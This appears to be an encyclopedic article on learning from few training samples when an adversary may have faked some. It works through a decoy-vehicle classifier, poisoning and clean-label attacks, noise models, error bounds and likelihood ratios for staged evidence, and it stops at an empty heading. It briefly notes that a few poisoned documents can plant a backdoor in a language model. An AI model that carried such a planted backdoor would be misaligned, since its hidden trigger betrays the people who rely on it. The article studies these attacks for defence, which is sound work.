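# Learning from few samples when an adversary may have faked some of them

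## Learning from few observations when some are made to deceive

Learning from few and partly false samples means fitting a statistical model to a small set of observations when an opponent may have tampered with some of them. The problem combines few-shot learning, in which a model must learn a new category from a handful of examples, with adversarial machine learning, which studies opponents who manipulate the data a model learns from or works on. Both fields have large literatures, but there is less work on their overlap. The problem matters most where observations are scarce because an enemy controls access to them. Military reconnaissance is the clearest example, but a security firm with five specimens of a new computer virus faces much the same problem.

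Suppose an analyst wants a program that decides whether the object in a distant sensor's recording is a real military vehicle or a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. She has ten recordings to train it on, five of real vehicles and five of decoys, and twenty more to test it on. The opponent who owns the vehicles knew that someone was watching and may have falsified one training recording in each class and two of the test recordings. The analyst does not know which ones.

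### Training, testing and few-shot learning

A *sample*, or observation, is one recorded example, together with its label if it has one. The analyst therefore has ten training samples (statisticians would say one sample of size ten, which is a different usage). In *training*, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's predictions agree with the labels as well as they can. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of security in machine learning, write the quantity that training makes small as

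r̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ l_h(x_i, y_i)

where h is the model, n the number of training samples, x_i the i-th recording, y_i its label, and l_h the penalty for a wrong prediction. This average over the data in hand is a stand-in. What the analyst cares about is the expected penalty over all the vehicles and decoys she will meet later, and nobody can compute that.

*Validation* is the attempt to estimate it. She keeps some samples out of training, the *hold-out set*, then runs the finished model on them and counts its mistakes. Three mistakes on twenty recordings make an *error rate* of 15%. Papernot and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that the training data, the test data and the cases in the field all come from the same source, in the same proportions. Most attacks break that assumption by changing either the training data or the cases in the field. They also note that the theory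 promises a low error only on average. A model can therefore score very well and still be badly wrong about very rare inputs, which an adversary can deliberately supply.

Ten recordings are far too few to train a modern neural network from scratch, so few-shot learning uses a *pretrained feature extractor*, a large model already trained on other data. The extractor turns each recording into a vector of numbers, with similar objects close together. The ten labelled recordings form the *support set*. The simplest method assigns a new recording to the class whose support samples are nearest to it on average. Researchers describe such tasks by the number of classes and the number of "shots", or labelled samples per class. The analyst has two classes and five shots.

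### How the US Army came to the problem

The US Army Research Laboratory came to the combined problem in stages. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) reports on a planning meeting that the laboratory held in November 2015 about future networks of sensors, robots and weapons. The paper calls learning a double-edged sword, because an enemy can let its opponents learn that a certain pattern of activity is normal and then do something harmful that fits the pattern.

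*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on a program that learns what ordinary traffic on an internet backbone looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. The attacker sends junk traffic along the route they later plan to flood, and increases the amount by a fixed percentage every week as the program retrains. When the increase was 5% or 15% a week, the program began to miss many more of the floods within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the attack took much longer but was harder to notice.

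*AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge* (Pham, 2017), a set of workshop slides, lists the laboratory's research gaps, with learning from small samples, dirty data and high clutter listed separately from adversarial learning in deceptive environments. One of the five research efforts planned later in the slides combines the two problems and was to establish how much certainty anyone can reach from data of small volume and questionable veracity. Pham attributed the gap to researchers' concentration on problems with large data sets and plenty of computing power, and to the fact that the "adversarial" settings in the literature were mostly mild ones such as random noise or spam.

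Kott and Stump (2019) give the fullest statement of the problem in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*. Kott (2018) had described it in nearly the same words in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, but without a remedy. The 2019 paper describes soldiers and machines in a ruined city, where the machines must learn on the spot from a few observations. Hardly any of these have a useful label, and a typical one is a snippet of video showing almost nothing but irrelevant rubble. Some mislead by accident, as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed, and some are "a product of intentional deception by the enemy". Kott and Stump, who were writing for themselves and not for the Army, contrasted this with ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which modern image recognition was developed, and judged the task far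 beyond the AI of the day. Better pretrained models have since made it much easier to learn from few observations, but they don't solve the problem of deciding which observations to believe.

The two authors made several suggestions for dealing with scarce data, including methods that treat each piece of data as representative of its neighbourhood. Their one suggestion for dealing with deception was to make learning part of a larger system of models and varied data that offers ways to check what a model has learned. One type of sensor can also help to resolve what another leaves ambiguous. The analyst might check her classifier's results against radio intercepts, or against a physical model of how fast an engine cools.

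The advice is sensible but very general. Kott and Stump give no procedure and no experiment, and the attacks they cite as evidence are altered images shown to a finished model, which is a different threat from false samples in the training data. An earlier version of the idea appears in the 2016 article, where Kott and colleagues hoped that size and variety would defeat deception because "lying consistently is difficult". But they were imagining something like a million connected devices per square kilometre. An analyst with ten recordings has few other sources to check them against, so her defence depends on whether those sources are out of the opponent's reach. Kott and Stump also want to leave behind methods that let each sample influence the model only slightly, because those methods need too much data. This conflicts with the aim of resisting deception, since a method that gives every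 sample more influence also gives more to any that the opponent has planted.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning published by NIST, the US standards institute. It sorts attacks by when the opponent acts. In *poisoning*, the opponent adds, alters, relabels or stages training samples so that the learned model makes the errors the opponent wants. In *evasion*, the opponent alters an input to the finished model, which may be sound, so that the model misjudges it. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign.

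Learning from partly false samples is a poisoning problem, in which the opponent corrupts the training data, for example by slipping a false recording into the analyst's ten. In evasion, the opponent waits until she has deployed the classifier and then paints its own tanks with a pattern that makes the classifier label them as decoys. A model trained on clean data can still be vulnerable to evasion, and inspecting inputs in the field does not fix a model that has already learned the wrong boundary.

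The two false test recordings fit neither heading well, but Huang and colleagues described the contest as a game that can include them. The defender picks a learning algorithm. The attacker, possibly knowing the choice, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data. The algorithm learns from the corrupted training set, and then someone compares its predictions with the labels in the corrupted evaluation set. In their account this last step represents use in the field, but a hold-out test has the same form. False test recordings mislead the analyst about how well the model works without changing the model itself.

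The catalogue dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that research on poisoning now covers classical methods, deep learning, models that retrain continually and large language models.

### What the adversary can do, know and want

Writers on the subject divide up the opponent's possible acts in slightly different ways. Six are worth keeping apart.

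| Act | What the opponent does | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Inserts an extra sample | Slips an eleventh recording into the archive |
| Replace | Swaps an honest sample for a false one | Overwrites a recording of a decoy |
| Relabel | Changes the label and leaves the recording alone | Marks a decoy as real |
| Perturb | Alters the recording slightly | Edits a few pixels or frequencies |
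| Stage | Arranges the scene and lets the sensor record it faithfully | Runs a heater inside a decoy while a drone passes |
| Withhold | Keeps honest samples from reaching the learner | Moves one type of vehicle only under cloud |

Adding samples to a very small set is a poor choice for an attacker, because an analyst who expects ten samples would notice an eleventh. Recent work on few-shot learning therefore assumes that the attacker replaces samples instead. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) lets the attacker arbitrarily change the recordings or labels of at most T support samples, but not the number of classes or shots. T is the total number of false samples across all classes, so the analyst's case, with one false sample in each of two classes, has T = 2.

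Unlike the other acts, staging and withholding require no access to her files. A *staged observation* is a true recording of a scene that the adversary arranged to mislead, so no checksum or access log will reveal it. When the adversary withholds an observation, there is no false sample to find.

Staging often produces *clean-label poisoning*, in which every false sample carries a label that a human checker would accept. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a realistic threat because the person who supplies a sample is often not the person who labels it. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, and antivirus software then labels it. In the vehicle example, the opponent could park a real tank with a cold engine under wet netting. A careful annotator would correctly label it "real", and the classifier would learn that real vehicles can look like that. If the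 opponent instead builds a decoy so good that the annotator takes it for a tank, the annotator gives it a wrong label in good faith, and the attack is no longer clean-label poisoning in the strict sense.

How much harm these acts do depends on what the opponent knows. In the catalogue, an attack is *white-box* when the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the model, *black-box* when it knows next to nothing, and *gray-box* when it knows something in between. Papernot and colleagues report experiments by Biggio and others on support vector machines, a classical type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. An attacker who flipped training labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier. One who started with the samples that the model classified most confidently did comparable damage by flipping about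 30%. With ten recordings, that would mean three false labels instead of four, and the analyst's opponent has only two. However, the opponent has more effective attacks than label-flipping, and the analyst cannot count on its ignorance. Defenders usually assume a white-box attacker because they want to know the worst case, whether or not they expect to meet it.

Attacks also differ in their aim. Huang and colleagues show this with two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing a very large vocabulary. Once the filter has trained on it, nearly every word looks suspicious, so legitimate mail goes to the spam folder and the user turns the filter off. In the focused attack, the attacker guesses the words of one particular message, perhaps a competitor's offer, and poisons only those.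 Both attacks worked when the attacker controlled no more than a tenth of the training messages.

General damage, the first aim, usually shows up in the ordinary error rate, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, but a single chosen error may not. If the adversary only wants one new missile launcher to pass as a decoy, the classifier can label all twenty test recordings correctly and still make that error. The third aim is a *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, that the adversary planted during training. In a 2017 attack that the catalogue lists as the first of its kind, the trigger was a small patch on an image.

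### Does chance or the adversary pick the false samples?

Proving anything about poisoned data requires specifying how much of it the adversary controls and how those samples were selected. The *budget*, k, is the largest number of samples the adversary may have falsified. The *contamination rate*, η, is the share of samples it controls. In the analyst's training set, k is 2, with at most one falsified sample in each class, so η is 2/10, or 0.2. In her test set, η is 2/20, or 0.1.

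Learning theory has two standard models of how the samples to be faked are selected. Under *malicious noise*, each sample independently falls under the adversary's control with probability η, and the adversary may replace it with anything. Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole clean data set first and chooses which samples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces malicious noise to Valiant's work in 1985 and notes that, at the same rate, nasty noise is at least as difficult to learn under. This follows from the definitions, since an adversary who can choose the samples can always imitate one who is given them at random. Both kinds of noise limit the accuracy that any learning method can guarantee.

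Malicious noise is roughly like a compromised relay station through which some of the recordings happen to pass. Nasty noise is like an agent inside the archive who can read all ten recordings before deciding which to overwrite. Staging falls somewhere in between, because the opponent chooses its scene carefully but does not know what else the analyst has.

With large data sets, the rate η means nearly the same thing under both accounts, because a probability of 0.2 applied to ten thousand samples yields very close to two thousand false ones. With only ten samples, malicious noise at η = 0.2 gives the adversary no samples about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and four or more about 12% of the time. An analyst who hears "20% contamination" and plans for exactly two false recordings has about a one in three chance of facing more. A fixed budget of false samples, which the adversary can place anywhere,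 is therefore a more useful assumption for small sets. The example allows one false recording in each class, whichever does the most damage.

### Why scarcity makes deception worse

Suppose the feature extractor reduces each recording to a single heat score. Five unaltered decoys score 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4, and five unaltered real vehicles average 10. The classifier puts the border halfway between, at 7. Now the opponent warms one decoy so that it scores 9 instead of 4, and runs one tank's engine hot so that it scores 15 instead of 10. The averages become 5 and 11, and the border moves to 8. The classifier now labels a real vehicle that scores 7.5 as a decoy. With five thousand recordings of each class, the same two changes would have moved the border by a thousandth of a point.

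A large data set reduces the weight of each sample and also lets the analyst learn what is normal. Most methods for cleaning a training set rely on the observation, which Vassilev and colleagues state, that poisoned samples tend to differ from honest ones. The decoy that scores 9 differs from those that score 3, 4, 4 and 5, but so might an honest decoy of another make, or one that had stood in the sun all afternoon. Five thousand recordings would show how often honest decoys reach 9, but four are too few. If the analyst discards every outlier, she may lose her only example of a type that she will meet again. An opponent who understands this will keep its falsifications within the wide range that four honest samples leave open.

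Testing is also harder. The analyst cannot learn from the recordings she sets aside for testing, and she has too few to spare any. The best test would use *trusted samples*, which the adversary is known not to have influenced, but few of these exist when the adversary controls what the sensors record. Each of her twenty test recordings counts for five percentage points, so the two false ones could make the measured error rate up to ten points too low or too high.

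## Setting a limit on the false samples and working out what the data can support

The analyst must herself choose the budget k, the number of false samples to allow for. For a given k, learning theory gives a lower bound on the error she can achieve with any method.

### Choosing the budget

It is better to base k on the opponent's access than on how many of the ten recordings look odd, because that count mostly measures how careless the opponent was. For each recording, the analyst lists everything it depended on (the flight, the relay that carried it, the archive, the person who labelled it) and asks which of these the opponent could have reached.

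Suppose five drone flights produced the ten training recordings, and each flight recorded one real vehicle and one decoy. An opponent who knew of one flight in advance could stage both scenes, which gives k = 2, with one false recording in each class. This is the budget in the running example. Now suppose only two flights produced all ten recordings, the first recording three objects of each class and the second two of each. An opponent who knew of the first flight in advance could falsify six recordings, a majority in both classes. She still has ten recordings and the opponent still knows of one flight, but k has tripled, so she should count the sources an adversary could control before she counts samples.

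Anything else that several recordings share has the same effect:

| What the opponent controls | What depends on it | k |
|---|---|---|
| One of five flights | One recording of each class | 2 |
| A relay that served three of the five flights | Three recordings of each class | 6 |
| The one person who labelled everything | All ten labels | 10 |

If she can't tell which relay the opponent might have reached, she should assume it was the busiest one. If k is ten, no learning method will help, and a second person should label the recordings before any training starts.

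All of this involves guesswork about the opponent, so it makes sense to repeat the rest of the analysis for several values of k. The opponent may have had time to stage only one of the two scenes (k = 1), or it may also have staged a scene on a second flight (k = 3). If the classifier would be good enough at k = 2 but not at k = 3, an investigator has good reason to find out whether news of a second flight leaked. If it would be useless even at k = 1, she can stop the analysis and look for better data.

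### What the recordings reveal about the budget

The recordings can sometimes prove that k is at least a certain size. They can't prove that it is no larger.

Proving a minimum number of false samples requires an assumption about the true *decision rule*, the function that maps each recording to "real" or "decoy". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the standard theory assumes the true rule belongs to some known family, since without any regularity in the labels there would be nothing to learn. The analyst's family might be all the rules that return "real" when an object's heat score exceeds some threshold. If every threshold contradicts at least three of her ten labels, and the true rule is in that family, then at least three samples are false.

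Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, combines this check with a second one, which uses knowledge of how common different inputs are. Take a candidate rule c and a group of recordings F, such as those that show an object under netting. If c is the true rule, the adversary must have falsified roughly this share of the samples:

(share of samples that c mislabels or that belong to F) − (share of all cases in the field that belong to F)

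Suppose four of the ten recordings show netting, c mislabels one of the other six, and netting covers only 10% of objects in the field. The formula gives 5/10 − 1/10, so about four recordings would have to be false. This figure is only approximate, because the formula is subject to sampling error, which is large with ten samples. Even if all ten recordings are genuine, a feature that occurs in 10% of cases will appear in three or more of them about 7% of the time, so an analyst who checks thirty such features should expect about two to look planted.

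No similar calculation gives a maximum number of false samples, because an opponent can make them all agree with some wrong rule in the family, leaving no contradictions to count. The exception is when labels flip purely by chance. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes a procedure for that case, due to Angluin and Laird. With random flips at rate η, the true rule contradicts a share η of the labels and every other rule contradicts more, so the smallest rate of contradiction in a large data set is close to η. The procedure guesses an upper bound on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and stops when the data support the guess. Even with only two candidate rules and a 5% risk of failure, the first guess requires 163 samples. An analyst with ten samples has too few to use the procedure, which also doesn't apply to her case because her false samples didn't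 arise by chance.

### Two rules that fit the same data

There is a limit to how low an error on new cases any method can guarantee, because the adversary can pick two rules that disagree on some of the cases and corrupt the samples so that the data look the same whichever rule is true. Blanc credits the version of this argument for nasty noise, in which the adversary chooses which samples to corrupt, to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002).

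Suppose four of the analyst's ten recordings show a warm object under netting, and such objects make up 40% of what the sensor will detect in the field. Their sensor readings all look alike. Rule A classifies these objects as real vehicles and Rule B classifies them as decoys, but the rules agree about everything else.

- If A is true, all four netted objects are real, and the opponent relabels two of them as decoys.
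- If B is true, all four are decoys, and the opponent relabels two of them as real.

Either way, the analyst receives six ordinary recordings and four netted ones, two with each label. No method can determine from these whether A or B is true. A *fixed* rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, must choose one answer for netted objects. If that answer is wrong, the rule errs on 40% of all cases. In general, the two rules differ on a share 2η of the cases, the adversary corrupts half of the samples from those cases, and a fixed rule can't guarantee an error below 2η.

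The opponent in this argument puts both of its false samples in the same class. Both false labels would be "decoy" under rule A and "real" under rule B, so the analyst's assumption of at most one false sample per class excludes both cases. The opponent can still cause confusion with one netted recording under each label, but only in 20% of cases. If the analyst has good reason to believe that the false samples are spread out in some way, she should write that down along with k.

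Under malicious noise, where chance decides which samples the adversary controls, the limit is lower. Diochnos gives a short proof of it, adapted from Kearns and Li (1993). Let netted objects make up 25% of cases in the field. Each sample falls to the adversary with probability 0.2, and whenever one does, the adversary replaces it with a netted object that has the wrong label. The remaining 80% of samples are honest, and a quarter of those, 20% of the total, show netted objects with the right label. The learner therefore sees netted objects labelled "real" and "decoy" equally often, whichever rule is true, and a fixed rule may be wrong on 25% of cases. If ε is the share of netted objects in the field, the labels balance when

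(1 − η) · ε = η, which gives ε = η / (1 − η)

The figure is 25% instead of 40% because the malicious adversary can't choose which honest recordings to replace, so it can't target those of netted objects. It can only add false recordings to the honest ones that randomly remain. By the same formula, guaranteeing an error below 5% requires a malicious noise rate below 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, which is less than one recording in twenty.

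Both limits are close to exact. According to Blanc, the simplest method, which chooses the rule in the family that contradicts the fewest labels, gets arbitrarily close to them given enough samples. Both limits also describe worst cases, which require a common kind of input that the classifier cannot divide further and an adversary who knows which kind it is.

### Rules that toss a coin

A fixed rule loses this game because it must give each netted object a definite label. A classifier that instead tosses a coin for each netted object is wrong on half of them whichever rule is true, so its error is 20% in the nasty example and 12.5% in the malicious one. In practice, the classifier would report a 50% chance that the object is real. Blanc's paper works out how much such *randomised* rules can improve on fixed ones.

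For malicious noise, the best possible error is exactly half the limit for fixed rules, or ½ · η/(1 − η). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no method could do better. But with a sample of reasonable size, they could only get down to 6/7 of the limit for fixed rules, which is 21.4% at a noise rate of 20%. They could reach half the limit only with more samples than there are possible inputs.

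Because the learner doesn't know which samples are honest, Blanc's method looks for a randomised rule that does well on every set that might be. With ten samples of which two are false, that means *every* set of eight that some candidate rule fits perfectly. On each set, the randomised rule may make one mistake on average, which is 12.5% of eight. In the netting example, a coin toss meets this limit. Rule A fits the six ordinary recordings and the two netted ones labelled "real", and the coin gets one of those two wrong on average. Rule B fits the same six and the two labelled "decoy", and the coin again gets one of the two wrong on average. When there are many candidate rules, a plain coin is not enough, and the method builds its probabilities from majority votes among seven rules at a time.

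Under nasty noise, the same method guarantees an error of at most 3η/2. In the example of ten recordings, the rule makes one mistake on the eight honest recordings that remain and may also be wrong about the two that the adversary overwrote, so its error can reach 30%. Blanc proves that no method can guarantee less if it has to work for any mix of inputs, although the coin toss had an error of only 20% in the netting example. The proof uses a more devious adversary. Suppose wheeled launchers make up 20% of the objects in the field, netted objects another 20%, and hundreds of rare types the rest. The adversary removes launchers from the data until they are about as scarce as any rare type, and gives the remaining few the wrong label. It replaces the removed launchers with falsely labelled netted objects. The learner then errs on half of the netted objects and all of the launchers, which comes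 to 10% plus 20%. It can't detect the false launcher labels, because in the data launchers look like one more rare type that is probably labelled correctly.

An analyst who knew that a fifth of the vehicles in the field were launchers would notice that they were missing. When the learner knows how common each kind of input is, the limit under nasty noise falls to η, or 20%. Blanc shows that unlabelled samples can replace exact knowledge of these frequencies, provided that the adversary has not tampered with them and there are somewhat more of them than labelled samples. The analyst might use old images of the whole vehicle park, taken before the opponent knew that anyone was watching.

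The table gives all five limits for budgets of one, two and three false samples out of ten. In the two malicious rows, these budgets stand for noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Type of rule and noise | Limit | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | 25% | 42.9% |
| Fixed, nasty | 2η | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Randomised, malicious | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.6% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
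| Randomised, nasty | 3η/2 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Randomised, nasty, frequency of inputs known | η | 10% | 20% | 30% |

At k = 3, a fixed rule facing a nasty adversary may do worse than tossing a coin for everything. The best randomised rule is only five points better than the coin unless the analyst knows the mix of inputs. She could therefore guarantee very little if a third recording were false.

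Blanc points out that the high limits for fixed rules depend on a single, frequently recurring input. Where no input is common, one can toss the coin once for each possible input and keep the result, which gives a fixed rule that does about as well as the randomised one. Two sensor recordings are almost never identical, so in principle the analyst could do this. However, her classifier would then give different answers to two nearly identical pictures of the same tank, which her superiors might find hard to accept.

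### More data at the same rate

None of these limits falls as the data set grows. The argument about rules A and B depends only on proportions, so it also holds for four thousand netted recordings out of ten thousand, two thousand of them relabelled. Blanc states the 3η/2 limit for a learner with unlimited samples.

A lower rate of false samples does help. If the analyst adds ninety recordings that the opponent could not have influenced, only two of the hundred samples are false, so η is 2% and the limit for a fixed rule under nasty noise falls from 40% to 4%. If the ninety come from the same compromised flights and relays, neither the rate nor the limit changes. Even a tiny rate does not protect against every attack, because a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, however much clean text surrounds them.

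Random label errors behave quite differently. Diochnos shows that if chance flips labels at rate η, a rule whose true error is R contradicts an expected share

η + R · (1 − 2η)

of the noisy labels. The best rule still has the fewest contradictions, and the noise only brings the scores closer together. At η = 0.2 the gaps between rules shrink to 60% of their former size, and the analyst can make up for that with about 2.8 times as many samples (1/0.6²). She can then push the error as low as she likes. "Twenty per cent of the labels are wrong" may thus describe a nuisance or a hard limit on what she can know, and it depends on whether someone chose them.

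### What smallness costs

The limits describe what is possible with as many samples as the method needs. Ten samples add an error of their own. Blanc's guarantees for malicious and nasty noise allow an excess error ε on top of the limit, and the number of samples needed to reach it is

n = O(d/ε²)

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the family of rules, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a heat score, d is 1, because a threshold can label a single recording either way but can't call the cooler of two objects real and the hotter one a decoy. For linear rules on a vector of 512 numbers, such as the output of a pretrained feature extractor, d is 513. Because ε is squared, halving the excess error takes four times as many samples.

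The O hides a constant factor, so the formula gives only a rough idea for a particular n. If the constant were 1, ten samples and a heat threshold would give an excess error of ε = √(1/10), or about 32%. Adding the 12.5% limit for malicious noise guarantees an error of at most about 44%, while a coin toss has an error of 50%. For the 512-number vector, the excess is above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Her classifier may do better than these bounds, because they have to cover every mix of inputs and every true rule in the family, and a good feature extractor usually makes the classes much easier to separate than in the worst case. But this theory gives no useful guarantee for a classifier trained on ten recordings. If she wants one, she would have to look for a guarantee about particular predictions.

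Under malicious noise, chance can also hand the adversary most of a small class. At a rate of 20%, it controls three or more of five recordings with probability

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the two classes is about 11%. Once most of a class is false, a vote or an average inside that class points the wrong way, and she would need outside help, such as a few trusted samples, to learn anything from it. With 25 recordings in a class and the same 20% rate, the adversary needs at least 13 of them for a majority, and the probability drops to 0.037%, or about one in 2,700.

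That calculation assumes that the opponent fakes each recording independently. Suppose instead that the 25 recordings came from five flights, five per flight, and the opponent compromises each flight with probability 0.2. It then gets a majority if it compromises at least three flights, which has a 5.8% chance, the same as for five independent recordings. If the recordings came from two flights, fifteen from one and ten from the other, the chance is 20%, because compromising the larger flight is enough. The expected share of false samples is 20% in all three cases, but for working out the chance of a false majority, her sample size is the number of independent sources.

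### When it helps the adversary to choose

For a fixed rule at a rate of 20%, letting the adversary choose which samples to corrupt raises the error limit from 25% to 40%. The choice matters more when the adversary can change only labels. Diochnos presents a result of Sloan's for an adversary that can relabel only randomly selected samples. At any rate below one half, the rule with the fewest contradictions still becomes as accurate as one likes as the data grow. At 20%, for example, the adversary can relabel only about a fifth of the netted objects, so correct labels outnumber false ones. An adversary that chooses its own samples can concentrate its relabelling on netted objects, and the limit for fixed rules is again 2η.

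*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* asks a narrower question: whether choosing helps the adversary against methods that run in a reasonable amount of time. The answer depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. If a method has to work for any mix of inputs, choosing helps only up to a point. The paper shows how to turn any efficient method with error τ under malicious noise into an efficient one with error of about

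τ · (1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 0.2, this turns 25% into 40% and 12.5% into 30%, the same pairs of figures as in the table. Blanc's later results show that no conversion can add less error than this one.

If the learner has to succeed on only one known distribution of inputs, choosing which samples to corrupt can help the adversary greatly. The paper constructs artificial problems in which an efficient method tolerates malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient method can do noticeably better than guessing under nasty noise at η/100, or at any other fixed fraction of η. Like most of cryptography, this result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In these problems, the learner has to recover a secret key that is spread over many samples. A malicious adversary can only add a sample that contradicts an honest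 one, so the learner can see that this bit of the key is in doubt. A nasty adversary can flip the bit by overwriting the honest sample, which leaves no contradiction for the learner to detect.

Nasty noise may be easier to handle in natural problems. The paper considers methods that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning that their output stays the same if someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. If such a method withstands malicious noise at a certain rate, an efficient method exists that withstands nasty noise at just under half that rate. A malicious adversary can imitate an overwritten sample by adding two false samples, one to cancel the honest sample and another to replace it. The analyst's nearest-average classifier does not ignore contradictory pairs. If someone adds a recording with a heat score of 16 to both of her honest classes, the averages rise from 4 and 10 to 6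 and 11, and the border moves from 7 to 8.5.

For ten recordings, computing time is hardly an obstacle, and the paper notes that with unlimited time a learner can reach an error proportional to η under either kind of noise. The analyst should worry more that an adversary that sees the whole data set can fit its corruptions to all of it, including any samples she sets aside to compare models. She should use the limits for nasty noise unless she knows that the adversary could not choose which recordings to alter.

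### Attacks on one chosen input

The limits so far are averages over everything the sensor will meet. An opponent with a single target, such as one launcher, can use all its false samples on that target.

An example from Diochnos shows how few false labels this can take. He considers a learner that sorts inputs into groups and gives each group the majority label of its samples. To make the learner wrong about a group, the adversary relabels just over half of the samples in it. If there are 100 recordings of ten equally common types of object, ten of each type, an adversary with a budget of six can reverse the label of any one type, which makes the classifier wrong on 10% of cases. That is within the 12% that the 2η limit allows, and an analyst who looks at the average might accept it. But the adversary could have picked any of the ten types, so a budget of 6% lets it force an error on any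 input it chooses before training.

In this family the VC dimension d equals the number of groups. To control a group of average size, the adversary must corrupt slightly more than 1/(2d) of the samples, so the budget that makes every input vulnerable shrinks as the family has more groups. With a hundred groups of equal size, just over 0.5% is enough. More flexible classifiers are therefore more exposed to an attack on one input, even if their average error under attack barely changes. But a group is safe if it holds more than 2k honest samples, because k relabelled ones can't outvote the rest. The analyst can check this separately for each prediction.

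Clean-label poisoning can also cause an error on an input the opponent chooses. Suppose all decoys score below 7 on the heat scale and all real vehicles score above it. In the analyst's set, the hottest decoy scores 5 and the coolest tank scores 9, so she puts the border halfway between them, at 7. The opponent warms a decoy to 6.9 and lets the drone record it. The border moves to 7.95, and a launcher that scores 7.5 now passes as a decoy. As long as every label is true, this opponent can move the border only within the gap between the hottest decoy and the coolest tank, so a tank that scores 9 or more will still be classified as real. More recordings near the border that the opponent hasn't influenced would narrow the gap, but with only five recordings of each class it is usually wide.

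## Weighing an observation that may have been staged

Checksums and access logs are useful for catching easier kinds of tampering, but they can't expose a staged scene. To judge the scene, the analyst has to estimate how probable the recording would be if the opponent wanted to fool her.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a drone records an object under a net and she must decide whether to label it "real". The claim is that the object is a real vehicle, and the report is that its engine looks warm. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the report appears when the claim is true and when it is false:

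L = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. If a real vehicle looks warm 90% of the time and an untouched decoy 1% of the time, perhaps because it stood in the sun, L is 0.9/0.01, or 90. Bayes' rule then updates the odds on the claim:

odds after the report = odds before the report × L

Even odds become 90 to 1, which is a probability of 98.9%.

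Now suppose the opponent would put a heater in a decoy 20% of the time. A decoy then looks warm if the opponent has heated it, or by accident in 1% of the other cases. Writing s for the probability of staging, and a and b for the 90% and the 1%,

L = a / (s + (1 − s) · b) = 0.9 / (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.01) = 0.9 / 0.208 ≈ 4.3

Starting from even odds, the probability that the object is real is now only 81%. If just one in ten netted objects is real, the same report raises that probability to only 32%, so the object is still more likely to be a decoy. A better sensor would hardly help, because nearly all the doubt comes from s. Even a sensor that never mistook an untouched decoy for a vehicle would raise the ratio to only 4.5.

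The calculation tests whether a label is true, so it doesn't flag a heated decoy that an annotator has correctly labelled "decoy". For that recording, the analyst should test a different claim, such as "ordinary decoys get this hot", and ask how often the opponent would stage a hot decoy if that claim were false.

### Five reports or five channels

Suppose the drone passes over the object five times and it looks warm every time. Without staging, and with independent errors, the ratio would be 90⁵, or nearly six billion. But a heater that fools the sensor on the first pass also fools it on the other four, so

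L = 0.9⁵ / (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.01⁵) ≈ 0.59 / 0.2 ≈ 3

This is less than the 4.3 for a single report, because a real vehicle would look warm on all five passes only 59% of the time, while a heated decoy always would. If a real vehicle that looks warm on one pass also looks warm on all the others, the ratio stays at about 4.3. No number of passes can raise the ratio above 5 in either case, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least 0.2.

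Now suppose the five reports come from five channels, such as engine heat, radio traffic, radar, engine noise and track marks in the soil. Assume each has the same error rates and the opponent must deceive each one separately, with a 20% chance of success each time. The ratios then multiply to (0.9/0.208)⁵, or about 1,500, and even odds become a probability of 99.9%. Two such channels give a ratio of about 19, which is higher than the same thermal camera could give in a thousand passes.

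Kott and Stump suggested checking one type of data against another, and these figures show how much that can help. But using five kinds of sensor doesn't make the channels independent if one plan can deceive them all. The US Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), advises planners to identify the paths that carry information to the enemy's decision maker, feed the same story through several of them, and surround the main false signal with the minor ones that would normally accompany it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the opponent would mount such a campaign across all five channels, and that otherwise it deceives each one separately as before. The ratio then falls from 1,500 to about 57, which is lower than the ratio of 90 for a single channel that the opponent doesn't know about and so can't stage anything for.

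### When agreement counts against a claim

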